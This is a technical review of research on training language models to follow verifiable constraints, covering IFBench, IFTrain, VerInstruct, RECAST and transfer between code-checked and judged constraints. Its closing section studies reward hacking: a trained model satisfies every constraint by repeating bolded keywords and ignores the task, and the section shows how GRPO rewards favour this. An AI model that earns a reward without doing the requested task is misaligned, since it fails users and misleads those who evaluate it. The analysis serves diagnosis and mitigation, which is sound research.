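Pyatkin and colleagues split one pool of constraints into 58 for testing (IFBench) and 29 for training (IFTrain). Some were constraints that people outside the research team had tried on chatbots, and the researchers wrote others to cover particular skills. Most of the 300 test prompts combine one or two constraints with a request held back from the public release of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

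| IFBench family | Types | Example | Nearest IFTrain constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| format | 14 | nest brackets at least five levels deep | put every word in square brackets |
| words | 13 | start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | include a palindrome |
| custom | 11 | list the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order | none |
| count | 9 | use at least N different conjunctions | use N letters |
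| ratio | 5 | write two statements for every question | none |
| copy | 3 | repeat the request with its first word changed | repeat the request unchanged |
| sentence | 3 | make each sentence N words longer than the last | start every sentence with a given word |

The custom family is unusual because its entries are complete prompts that include the task. In one, the model must list the European capitals above a certain latitude, in order, so it can fail by getting the geography wrong.

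IFTrain was designed to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests these skills too. So for five of the seven constraint families, a good IFBench score shows transfer between related constraints written by the same people. About ten of the 58 IFBench constraints have a near-duplicate in the training data.

IFTrain also overlaps with IFEval. It has a version of each of the four IFEval keyword types, and the template for repeating a word has the same wording in both lists. A model trained only on IFTrain has therefore practised part of IFEval.

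### How much the full list helped

The main recipe trains on IFTrain and IFEval's 25 types together, using GRPO. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to six models:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
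| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2 (base) | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |

The last three have no "before" scores because a base model has had no training as an assistant. All three assistants improved by at least 14 points on IFBench, more than the ten or so near-duplicates can explain. Even if Tülu had gone from failing all ten to passing all ten, its score would have risen by about 17 points, less than the 19 it gained. Tülu already passed some of them and probably still fails others.

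The gains seem uneven, though. The published breakdown covers only the count, format, words and sentence families. The model trained from Qwen2.5's base version scored between 67% and 71% on each of these, but only 53.7% on the whole benchmark. Some of the difference comes from prompts with two constraints, which the model fails if it misses either one. But Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, count only 44 such prompts among the 300. Even with these prompts, the overall score would have been about 65% if the model had also averaged 68% on the other three families. It must have done much worse on ratio, custom and copy constraints combined.

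A rough estimate for the Tülu model is consistent with this. If all 58 types appear equally often and failures within a prompt are independent, the model's average rose from 26% to 54% on the four published families, but only from about 33% to 36% on the other three. Sixteen of the 19 types in those three families are ratio or custom constraints, which have no counterpart in IFTrain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the custom prompts may be hard to improve on for other reasons, such as the knowledge of geography they require. Publishing the missing scores for the three families would settle the question.

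Two training changes that added no constraint types also had large effects. Training the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave an IFBench score 9.5 points higher than training Tülu 3, which is built on it. The base models wrote out their reasoning before answering and could use up to 10,240 tokens, five times as many as the other models. In another experiment, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multi-turn conversations in which the user asks for a constraint only after seeing a first answer. Its score on ordinary IFBench prompts rose from 45.9% to 54.8%, while its IFEval score fell from 89.1% to 86.6%.

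Models can improve somewhat on new constraints without being trained on any constraints. Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with RLVR on maths problems alone. Their average success rates rose by 6.5 and 7.9 percentage points on IFEval, and by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench. However, the share of IFBench prompts they satisfied at least once in 32 attempts fell by 6.7 and 3.7 points, so the models became more consistent on some prompts but stopped succeeding on others. These gains are small compared with Tülu's 19 points, but researchers should rule out this kind of general improvement before attributing a 3-point gain to extra constraint types.

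### What current scores can show

When IFBench came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. By May 2026, Ai2 reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page for November 2026 lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, so the top score hardly changed in six months.

These scores are weaker evidence of generalization than the 2025 ones because the 58 constraints, their checkers and IFTrain are now all public. A developer can train on similar constraints, or on the same ones with different requests, much as earlier developers did with IFEval. Unless we know which constraints a model trained on, we can't tell which parts of the test are new to it.

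The IFBench ranking is weak evidence that such training matters. In the May figures, Claude Opus 4.7 tied with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's general index. On IFBench, the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, against 73.9% for GPT-5.4 and 77.1% for Gemini. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding or tool use. His claim is consistent with the gap, but the gap could also come from differences in how much priority the models give an odd constraint relative to the user's task.

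### Adding types

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model five times to measure the effect of a longer list of constraints. Every run used all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's templates. IFEval accuracy was highest with all 25, while IFBench accuracy was "less affected" by the number of templates. They still conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalization.

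The experiment gives little support to the conclusion that training on more constraint types helps with new ones. The added templates are the ones IFEval tests, so the rise in IFEval scores isn't generalization. The training data covers a fifth of IFEval's constraint types in the first run and all of them in the last. The researchers report that the extra templates made less difference on IFBench, which tests new constraints.

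The result also doesn't show that variety is useless. The shortest list already had 34 types, and most of the benefit may come from going from 5 types to 20. The added templates also displaced other training constraints. If the number of prompts stayed the same and the generator drew evenly from the list, IFTrain's share of the constraints would have fallen from 85% in the first run to 54% in the last. IFTrain resembles IFBench more closely than IFEval does, so this reduction should have lowered the IFBench score. A flat result could mean that greater variety made up for the loss.

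A modest effect would also be hard to detect. With 300 prompts and a success rate near 45%, the standard error of a single score is about 2.9 percentage points, so two runs can differ by several points by chance.

The experiment also lacks a run on IFEval's 25 types without IFTrain. The nearest substitute is the released Tülu 3 model, whose final training stage was RLVR on maths and on constraints from IFEval's list. That stage raised IFEval accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4% and IFBench accuracy from 25.5% to 28.9%. The newer recipe reached 44.6% on IFBench, but it also raised IFEval accuracy by 11 points. It used several times as many constraint prompts, with more constraints in each and wider ranges of values. Much of its advantage on IFBench could therefore come from more or harder training prompts rather than the 29 extra types.

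To isolate the effect of the number of types, a builder could train on 5, 10, 20 and 29 of IFTrain's constraints while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. Each size would need several randomly chosen subsets, because a list of 5 that included palindromes and word positions would prepare a model for IFBench better than a list of five ways of copying.

### Removing families

Pyatkin and colleagues also removed four IFEval families from training, one at a time: letter case, detectable format, length and keywords. Removing length or keywords lowered IFEval accuracy most. Removing letter case or detectable format barely changed it, leaving it at about 89.7%.

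The results may mean that a model can learn letter case and format from other families but needs direct training on length and keywords. Or the Tülu model may have had little left to learn about letter case and format. Before training, it already satisfied 94.2% of detectable-format constraints and 82.9% of letter-case constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length.

The size of each family matters too. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports IFEval accuracies by family for many models, and the number of constraints in each family can be inferred from those percentages. For example, GPT-4's 84.05% on keywords is 137 out of 163. The nine families total 834 constraints, which matches the total from Wei and colleagues' count of prompts with one, two and three constraints.

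If nothing transferred, a removed family would stay at its starting score while every other family reached its fully trained score. The expected loss would then be the removed family's missed improvement multiplied by its share of the 834 constraints.

| Removed family | Constraints in IFEval | Score before training | Score after full training | Expected loss with no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
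| length | 143 | 68.6% | 89.3% | 3.5 points |
| keywords | 163 | 79.3% | 95.4% | 3.1 points |
| letter case | 89 | 82.9% | 92.0% | 1.0 point |
| detectable format | 157 | 94.2% | 99.2% | 0.9 points |

The two families that hurt most when removed are the two at the top of this table, so the published ranking is what one would expect even if no family helped any other. Removing letter case or detectable format can hardly lower the score, whether or not the model learns them from the rest. (The losses are in the percentage of constraints satisfied. If the "detectable" column in the published breakdown also includes detectable content, the last figure is 1.3.)

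Removing the length and keyword families from training lowered performance on them. Transfer from the other families was therefore incomplete, though it could still have been substantial.

It would be more useful to score the removed family by itself. If b is its score before training, f its score after training on everything, and h its score when training leaves it out, then

transfer = (h − b) / (f − b).

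If the model's length score had reached 80% without length constraints in training, transfer would be (80 − 68.6) / (89.3 − 68.6), or 55%. For detectable format, f − b is only 5 points, so even this measure would mostly reflect noise. A weaker starting model would leave a larger gap to measure.

It also matters whether IFTrain's constraints stayed in the training data, which is unclear from the description of the experiment. If they did, a model trained without IFEval's keywords family would still have practised including, avoiding and repeating words. The drop in performance from removing keywords suggests either that IFTrain's constraints were also absent or that they did not fully replace IFEval's.

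### Families missing from VerInstruct

VerInstruct provides a different kind of test because its constraints come from existing responses instead of IFEval's templates. Peng and colleagues sort these constraints into five types: length, keyword, format, content and style. Length and keyword constraints make up 22.3% of the total.

Training on VerInstruct raised the IFEval score of a Tülu 3 model previously trained only with supervised fine-tuning from 68.4% to 84.5%, using prompt-level strict scoring. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. Peng and colleagues report clear improvements in most IFEval families, with larger gains for the types VerInstruct covers. They take this as evidence that the training generalizes to unseen types.

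The five labels do not cleanly separate the covered families from the missing ones. The researchers generated the format, content and style constraints by giving a language model a prompt with ten headings, including the output language, a specific opening or closing sentence, forbidden expressions, and capital letters for key phrases.

| IFEval family | Related material in VerInstruct | Reported change |
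|---|---|---|
| length | length constraints | larger improvement |
| keywords | keyword constraints | larger improvement |
| detectable format | format constraints | improvement |
| detectable content | "content" constraints, but about meaning and emphasis | larger improvement |
| letter case | capitals for key phrases | improvement |
| punctuation | forbidden expressions | improvement |
| combination | no close match | improvement |
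| opening and closing text | specific first or last sentences | no clear improvement |
| language | output language | none possible, already at 100% |

The most convincing case of transfer is the combination family, which asks the model to repeat the prompt before answering or to give two separate responses. Nothing in the ten headings closely resembles either task. Detectable content may be another good example, although Peng and colleagues count it as covered. Both taxonomies use the label "content", but IFEval applies it to postscripts and placeholders, while VerInstruct's content constraints concern what a response emphasises.

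The model didn't clearly improve on constraints on opening and closing text, even though it had plenty of related practice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* analysed a sample of about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts and found that 18% of the code-checkable constraints specified how the response should begin, and another 4% specified how a particular paragraph should begin. IFEval instead tests closing phrases and wrapping the whole response in quotation marks, so practice with openings may not have been relevant, even though these constraints belong to the same family.

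Peng and colleagues stopped training when the model's IFEval score stopped improving, and used IFEval to choose which saved version to report. IFEval was therefore not a completely independent test, although this probably accounts for little of the 16-point gain. They also didn't train a comparison model with one family taken out, so nobody knows how much better the model would have done on the missing families with direct practice.

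Before training, the same researchers sampled 64 responses from each model to every IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully correct response was over 20 points higher than the success rate for a single response. The models could already satisfy many of these constraints but often didn't. Training on other constraints might help just by making a model attend more to the constraints in a prompt. That would explain gains on requests such as repeating the prompt or leaving out commas, which take little skill. It would help less with alternating between odd and even numbers of syllables, which a model may be unable to do even when it attends to the request.

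If so, "transfer" covers two effects that require different lists of constraint types. A fairly short list might be enough to teach a model to prioritize constraints, but skills such as counting or copying would need types that exercise them. None of the experiments described so far separates these effects. Comparing single-attempt scores with success over many attempts, before and after training, could help separate them.

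### An earlier study with noisier data

Before RLVR became common, researchers needed responses that satisfied the constraints they wanted to teach. He et al. made 1,467 training prompts, most with three to five of IFEval's constraints. Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote the first responses, and IFEval's programs identified which constraints each one broke. GPT-3.5 Turbo then fixed these one at a time. Only 35% of the finished responses satisfied every constraint in their prompt.

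Some families had more errors than others. The table compares the accuracy of the repaired responses with the model's IFEval scores before and after supervised training on those responses.

| Family | Correct in training data | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening and closing text | 85.6% | 29.9% | 79.1% |
| language | 82.0% | 25.8% | 96.8% |
| keywords | 77.3% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
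| punctuation | 70.9% | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| detectable format | 68.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| detectable content | 68.1% | 83.0% | 79.3% |
| letter case | 66.6% | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| length | 52.3% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| combination | 25.0% | 7.7% | 6.2% |

The model improved by 49 and 71 points on the two families with the cleanest data. It didn't improve on combination constraints, where three quarters of the training responses were wrong. It got slightly worse at detectable content, where the training responses were less accurate than its own IFEval answers had been. Difficulty explains some of this pattern, since a constraint that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails to follow is likely to be hard for Llama-2 too. Still, adding a difficult type to this kind of dataset may mostly add bad examples of it.

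Filtering out bad examples helps, but it changes the mix of constraint types. Training on only the 515 fully correct responses gave a prompt-level IFEval score of 44.5%, close to the 46.2% from all 1,467 and well above the 39.0% from a random 515. Scores for detectable format and letter case were about 10 points higher than with the full set, but punctuation fell from 51.5% to 16.7%. RLVR avoids training on wrong responses, but the model learns nothing from a constraint type it never gets right.

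In one test of how far the training carried over, He and colleagues wrote 200 prompts with constraints from the same families but with new wording and details, such as hash signs in place of asterisks or XML in place of JSON. Their best model, which also used preference training, satisfied 55.7% of these constraints, against 42.3% for the original Llama-2. On IFEval, the scores were 59.7% and 42.2%. The gain on the new prompts was therefore about three quarters of the gain on IFEval, though the new prompts also had more constraints each.

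Transfer to new families was much weaker. On FollowBench, whose constraints differ almost entirely from IFEval's, the overall score of the model trained without preferences rose only from 42.0% to 42.4%. Its style score fell from 84% to 74% and its situation score from 42.7% to 37.3%. However, its accuracy on prompts that mix constraints from several families rose from 25.9% to 38.8%. The model seems to have learned something about handling several constraints at once, without getting better at most individual kinds.

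He et al. write that models trained on certain constraints "can hardly generalize to unseen constraints directly", although they say in their abstract that the method generalizes well. The IFBench results are more encouraging, but the two studies differ in almost every respect, since the later one used newer models, reinforcement learning, far more prompts and a test that shares skills with its training list. FollowBench also relies largely on judged constraints, so its scores combine the effects of a new constraint family and a new way of checking.

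### Tests from 2026

A search of 2026 papers found no experiment that removes constraint types or families one at a time and scores each separately. Much of that year's work changes the algorithm and keeps the list of types fixed. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, for example, took their 26 types from He and colleagues and tested on IFEval, FollowBench and prompts generated in the same way as their training data. This is reasonable for comparing versions of GRPO, but it can't show whether the choice of types mattered.

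Wei and colleagues come closer to testing this by training on IFTrain without IFEval's own templates. They continued training maths-trained models on IFTrain, and average success rose on both IFEval and IFBench. So models can improve on IFEval without training on its templates, which is unsurprising because many of IFEval's constraint types have a version in IFTrain. Each setting had only one training run.

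LIFT-Bench could provide a test further from IFTrain, because other people wrote most of its constraints. The LIFT generator can also use some of IFTrain's constraints, but Goldstein and colleagues left those out of the released data. The main code-checked types that remain are output language, letter case, emoji counts, and the presence or frequency of keywords. Only the keyword constraints have a direct counterpart in IFTrain. Testing a model on LIFT-Bench before and after training it on IFTrain alone would show whether training on one team's constraints helps with another's. The fairest comparison would use only the code-checked constraints in LIFT's whole-response prompts, so that the scope and the checking method stayed the same.

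## Transfer between constraints checked by code and by judgment

A constraint like "Use bullet points" is worded the same whether a program or another model checks it, so a language model in training has no information about which one will score its response. When researchers train on code-checked constraints and test on judged ones, they change both the subject of the constraints and the accuracy of the reward, so they can't tell which change affected the results. Programs check things like word counts, while judge models check things like tone and miss more violations than programs do.

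### Why builders divide by checker first

The main reason is that constraints checked by judgment take more compute and money than those checked by code. When Peng and colleagues trained on VerInstruct, their judge model, QwQ-32B, occupied eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to score each batch of responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. A word counter takes almost no time. Judged constraints also cost more to generate. Guo and colleagues spent about $175 building RECAST, including $70 to write the judged constraints, while extracting the code-checked ones required no paid model calls.

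A training program also needs to know which checker to call. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) expresses this as a function with two branches:

```
check(constraint, response) =
    program's verdict   if the constraint is code-checked
    judge's verdict     if the constraint is judged
```

*STAIF* (2026) trains on each kind of constraint in a separate stage. It first uses preference training for constraints checked by judgment (47% of the data), then RLVR for those checked by code, on the grounds that preference training gives too weak a signal about those.

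When a reward combines code checks with a judge's verdicts, its builder has to decide how much each counts. The average RECAST prompt has 8.6 judged and 4.8 code-checked constraints, and the reward is the share satisfied, so judged constraints account for about 64% of it. VERIF averages the scores for the two kinds, so judged constraints account for only half of the reward, although they make up 78% of the constraints.

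Constraints checked by code and by judgment can also differ in how they score near misses. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) trains a small reward model that returns the probability that a response satisfies a judged constraint. A response rated 70% likely to be formal enough earns 0.7 for tone, while a response one word over the limit earns nothing for length. Replacing the probabilities with yes/no verdicts lowered the trained model's score from 71.7% to 69.9% on IFEval and from 49.1% to 47.1% on FollowBench.

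### How accurate each checker is

On Peng et al.'s reward benchmark, Peng and colleagues also tested a judge without reasoning, and they scored the combination separately on each kind of constraint:

| Checker | Worse response breaks only code-checkable constraints | Worse response breaks only judged constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| programs | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
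| Qwen2.5-72B, without reasoning | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The combination does about as well on each kind of constraint as the better checker does alone. Reasoning helps the judge much more with code-checkable constraints than with judged ones. But even the best arrangement picks correctly in fewer than half of the pairs that differ on a judged constraint.

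For training, the more important figure is the share of violations a checker catches. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared checkers with human labels in *Precision over Diversity*, using responses from the model they were about to train. Programs caught 81% of the responses that broke a code-checked constraint. Qwen3-32B caught only 21% of those that broke a judged constraint when it assessed all of a prompt's constraints together, and 55% when it assessed them one at a time.

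Scoring constraints separately seems to help the trained model too. In *Instructions are all you need*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% on FollowBench after training with QwQ-32B's verdict on each constraint, and 45.8% after training with a single verdict on the whole set. Part of this gain may come from partial credit, because a single verdict gives zero both to a response that satisfies four of five constraints and to one that satisfies none.

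Guo and colleagues report 90.1% agreement between people and the model that filtered RECAST's judged constraints. By their description, though, people checked constraints the model had rejected. The result suggests that the model's rejections are usually right, but it doesn't measure how many violations the model misses.

### RECAST's held-out experiment

RECAST takes its prompts and responses from Tülu 3 Persona IF, a public dataset. Nine programs check each response for properties that a template can describe. If the response is valid JSON, for example, a program can add a request for JSON. For the judged constraints, a language model picks the types that apply to the response, writes several constraints of each type and discards any that the response doesn't satisfy. Four models then each write a version of the prompt that includes the new constraints, and vote on the best one.

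To test transfer, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of this data: one with all 19 types, one with only the ten judged types and one with only the nine code-checked types. They tested every model on both kinds of constraint and used a model trained on the original Persona IF data as a baseline.

They draw two conclusions. One is that training needs both kinds, because a model trained on one kind did worse on the other than the model trained on everything. The other is that each kind transfers, because both restricted models beat the baseline on the kind they had not practised. These are compatible, since partial transfer would produce both results. How much transfer there was depends on where the restricted models fell between the baseline and the full model, and their scores appear only in a chart. The scores at either end are available as numbers, however. They give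 the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint of the given kind:

| Level | Judged: baseline | Judged: all 19 types | Code-checked: baseline | Code-checked: all 19 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5 constraints) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 (10 constraints) | 70.5% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 (15 constraints) | 55.5% | 63.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 (all constraints) | 42.0% | 52.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
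| Average | 62.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 12.5% |

On judged constraints, the full model beats the baseline at every level, by about 7 points on average, which leaves room to detect partial transfer. On code-checked constraints there is very little room. The full model trails the baseline at two levels and leads by less than 2 points on average, or 14 responses out of 800 if each level has 200 prompts. Guo and colleagues write that the model trained only on judged constraints "clearly outperforms the baseline" on code-checked ones. They also say it did worse than the full model. If so, its average lead over the baseline was smaller than 14 responses out of 800, though its lead at a single level could have been larger.

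The code-checked half of the test may be a poor measure. At Level 1, where each prompt has only five constraints across both kinds, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied every code-checked constraint in 25.5% of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 18.5%. Since a leading model and a small one both fail this often, some checks may be faulty or some constraints nearly impossible to meet.

A further problem is that the held-out kind was probably never absent. The seed prompts almost certainly contained code-checked constraints before Guo and colleagues added any:

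- The developers of Tülu 3 used IFEval's list to write other constraint prompts for the same project.
- The instructions for adding constraints in RECAST tell the model to leave alone any that the prompt already contains.
- Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% on IFEval after training on Persona IF alone. Seven other instruction datasets took the same model no higher than 46.4%.

Unless Guo and colleagues removed these constraints, the model meant to be trained only on judged types was also trained on code-checked ones. Its lead over the baseline would then show that adding judged constraints to data with code-checked ones helps, which is a weaker result than transfer from judged constraints alone. Transfer from code-checked to judged constraints is less affected, although Persona IF prompts may well specify a tone or a role too.

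RECAST's lead over the baseline could also come from better responses, since four newer models rewrote them. Guo and colleagues tested this by pairing the new responses with the original prompts. The Llama model trained on these pairs averaged 27.0% across all the test's measures, almost the same as the baseline's 26.96%, while full RECAST reached 30.5%. So the improvement seems to require adding the constraints to the prompt.

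The held-out comparison appears to use supervised fine-tuning, in which no checker scores the model's own responses, so it mainly reflects differences in subject. Reinforcement learning on both kinds of constraint gives a hint about the effect of the reward. It raised average success on code-checked constraints from 12.5% to 15.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 15.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Success on judged constraints stayed at 70.0% and 71.1%, even though the judge determined most of the reward. This may be because the code-checked constraints had far more room for improvement, but a judge that misses many violations would produce the same pattern.

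### Rewarding one kind at a time

Peng and colleagues ran the most informative ablation on the reward. They trained the same Tülu 3 model on VerInstruct several times and changed only what earned the reward:

| What earned the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| both kinds, each with its own checker | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
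| both kinds, with the judge checking everything | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| judged constraints only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| code-checked constraints only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |

Rewarding only judged constraints gave about half of the full improvement on IFEval (7.8 of 16.1 points), although code checks every IFEval constraint. This gain is weaker evidence of strong transfer than its size suggests, because some of VerInstruct's judged constraints closely resemble IFEval's, such as those on forbidden expressions and capital letters, so the model had already trained on some of the same subjects under a different checker.

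Compared with using programs where possible, having the judge check every constraint lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, while leaving the code-checkable constraints out of the reward lowered it by 8.3. This suggests that without a program to check a constraint, it is better to reward it using a mediocre judge than to leave it out of the reward.

The code-only run is harder to explain. It did worst on IFEval, where it should have had an advantage, and on CFBench it finished 4 points below where it started. Peng and colleagues note that the data contains relatively few code-checked constraints and that models find them hard to follow, which left little reward to learn from. That could explain a small gain but not a loss. Since they changed the verification and apparently not the prompts, each prompt still included several judged constraints, and the model may have learned to ignore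 them because following them earned no reward.

Zeng and colleagues used the same dataset but built separate training sets, so that code-only training used prompts with only code-checked constraints. The table gives each model's gain in percentage points after training on code-checked constraints, judged constraints or both:

| Starting model | IFEval: code | IFEval: judged | IFEval: both | CFBench: code | CFBench: judged | CFBench: both |
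|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Here code-only training raised CFBench scores for all four models. If the difference from Peng and colleagues' result comes from the prompts, a builder who can't score judged constraints should delete them from the training prompts instead of leaving them there unrewarded. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies also used different starting models and judges. (Their CFBench percentages aren't comparable either. *Instructions are all you need* measured Peng and colleagues' trained model at 41%, not 72%, probably because one figure counts fully correct prompts and the other counts constraints.)

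Zeng and colleagues' table doesn't support the claim in their abstract that code-only training consistently beats training on both kinds of constraint. Averaged over five benchmarks, code-only training was ahead for two models and behind for the other two, always by less than 0.6 points. On CFBench, training on both kinds was never worse and was 2 or 3 points better for two models. Code-only training did have a higher average than judged-only training for every model.

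They attribute the weakness of judged-only training to the judge's errors, and one of their experiments supports this. They corrupted the programs' verdicts at random, so that some failing responses earned the full reward. Corrupting up to 10% did not lower scores, but corrupting more did. When they compared models at similar levels of error, code-only and judged-only training gave IFEval scores within half a point of each other. That suggests the checker's accuracy mattered more than the subject of the constraints, at least on IFEval. They contradict themselves about the same test on CFBench, first reporting a clear advantage for code-only training and then concluding that it failed to generalize.

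Neither CFBench nor FollowBench isolates transfer to judged constraints, because both also include constraints that code can check, such as word limits and formats. A model that improved only on those would still satisfy every constraint in more prompts. Zeng and colleagues don't report separate scores for the judged constraints.

The final recipe also keeps some judged constraints. It removes constraints that are practically impossible to satisfy and allows at most one judged constraint per prompt. With this recipe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.3% on IFEval and 57% on CFBench, compared with 80.8% and 49% after training only on code-checked constraints. The recipe made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

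The self-supervised papers of 2025 offer one more ablation. Ren and colleagues replaced the programs with their trained reward model, so that it supplied the whole reward:

| | Before training | Programs and reward model | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7% | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| CFBench | 36.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| FollowBench | 41.7% | 49.1% | 46.7% |
| ComplexBench | 55.2% | 60.7% | 59.0% |
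| Collie | 25.2% | 27.0% | 20.1% |

The model kept more than half of its improvement on the first four benchmarks. On Collie, which tests precise requirements on words and sentences, it ended 5 points below its starting score. *Instructions are all you need*, by largely the same team, reports identical differences for the five benchmarks, so the two papers describe one experiment. Neither paper includes a run with programs alone, so neither tests transfer from code-checked to judged constraints.

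### Skill or habit

If training on word limits improves a model's tone, the most likely cause is a general habit of attending to constraints. Some of Zeng and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. On FollowBench, Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.6 points from training on code-checked constraints, 7.3 from judged ones and 7.7 from both. If the model had been learning particular skills, such different training sets should have produced less similar gains.

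But a habit that covered every constraint would also have helped the code-only model in Peng and colleagues' ablation, and that model's CFBench score fell. If training does create a habit, it seems to cover only the constraints that affect the reward. When a prompt also contains constraints that never affect the reward, the model can learn to skip them.

Zeng and colleagues looked for the effect inside the model by measuring its attention to each part of the prompt. Attention shifted from the constraints towards the task after code-only training, and in the opposite direction after judged-only training. They conclude that the code-only model had internalized how to follow instructions and no longer needed to attend to the constraints as much. That is possible, but attention weights are an uncertain guide to what a model uses, and lower attention to the constraints could equally be a side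 effect of some other change.

A model can notice a constraint and still break it. *Instructions are all you need* describes a reasoning model that had to write a poem with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Before training, its reasoning included all three requirements, but its poem had 15 sentences, many commas and no title. After training, its poem met all three. GPT-4.1 also rated the model's responses on IFEval and CFBench as more consistent with its reasoning after training. Training may therefore improve how well the model follows its own plan, which would help with both kinds of constraint even if the model gets no better at noticing them.

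Several experiments could separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Result if the gain is a general habit | Result if the gain is a skill |
|---|---|---|
| train only on easy constraints, such as ending with a given word, and test on judged ones | about the same gain as from training on harder constraints | little or no gain |
| tell the untrained model to list the constraints and check each one before answering | much of the gain appears without training | the gain still requires training |
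| train on word limits, then test on sentence limits and on tone | similar gains on both | a much larger gain on sentence limits |
| score judged constraints that the untrained model never satisfies in many attempts | no gain | some gain |

Isolating the effect of the checker requires a separate control. A builder could choose constraints that both a program and a judge can assess, such as bullet points or the number of paragraphs, and train two models on the same prompts, one with the program's verdicts and the other with the judge's. Any difference between the models would then come from the reward.

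The last experiment in the table would also need human labels or a much better judge. If a judge catches 55% of violations and its errors are independent, a model that fails a constraint ten times in a row has a more than 99% chance of passing at least once. Nearly every judged constraint would appear to be within the untrained model's ability.

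## What happens when content is left out

A reward based only on code-checked constraints takes little compute and is fairly accurate, but it doesn't measure whether the response does the task. A model can then learn to satisfy every constraint with a useless response. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### How the task drops out of the reward

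The problem follows from a few ordinary decisions:

1. The builder lists only constraints that a short program can check.
2. The generator appends them to an existing request, which has no checker of its own, because no short program can tell whether an essay is any good.
3. In training, the checkers receive only the constraints and the response. Swapping the request for a different one would usually leave the reward unchanged.
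4. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If a real answer and a string of keywords both satisfy the constraints, they get the same score.

Real answers tend to break constraints more often than strings of keywords do, because every extra sentence is another chance to repeat a word or use a banned comma. This difference can push a model away from the task, whereas equal scores alone would not. Suppose a model writes two real answers and two strings of keywords, and only one of the real answers breaks its constraint. The real answers get rewards of 1 and 0, and the strings get 1 each. The GRPO scores are then about +0.58 and −1.73 for the real answers and +0.58 for each string. The real answers average −0.58 and the strings +0.58, so training makes the strings more likely.

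Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe the omission with Bayes' rule. For a request x and constraints c, the most probable response y is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term concerns whether the response satisfies the constraints, and the second concerns how plausible the response is given the request alone. A reward made only of constraint checks is a proxy for the first term and omits the second.

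Three of the 29 constraint types in IFTrain, the training list from Pyatkin and colleagues, require the model to copy the prompt without answering or following it.

Pyatkin and colleagues show this failure on the flower-shop problem from the start of this reference. The correct answer is a price cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The overtrained model repeats the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. Repeating them for long enough satisfies all four constraints, including the 972-word minimum.

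### The effect on other requests

The habit carries over to other prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues tested their Tülu-3-8B-DPO model on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses to general requests with those of a reference model. After constraint training, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests with definite answers fell much less. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 84.3 to 83.2, and MMLU from 68.7 to 66.4.

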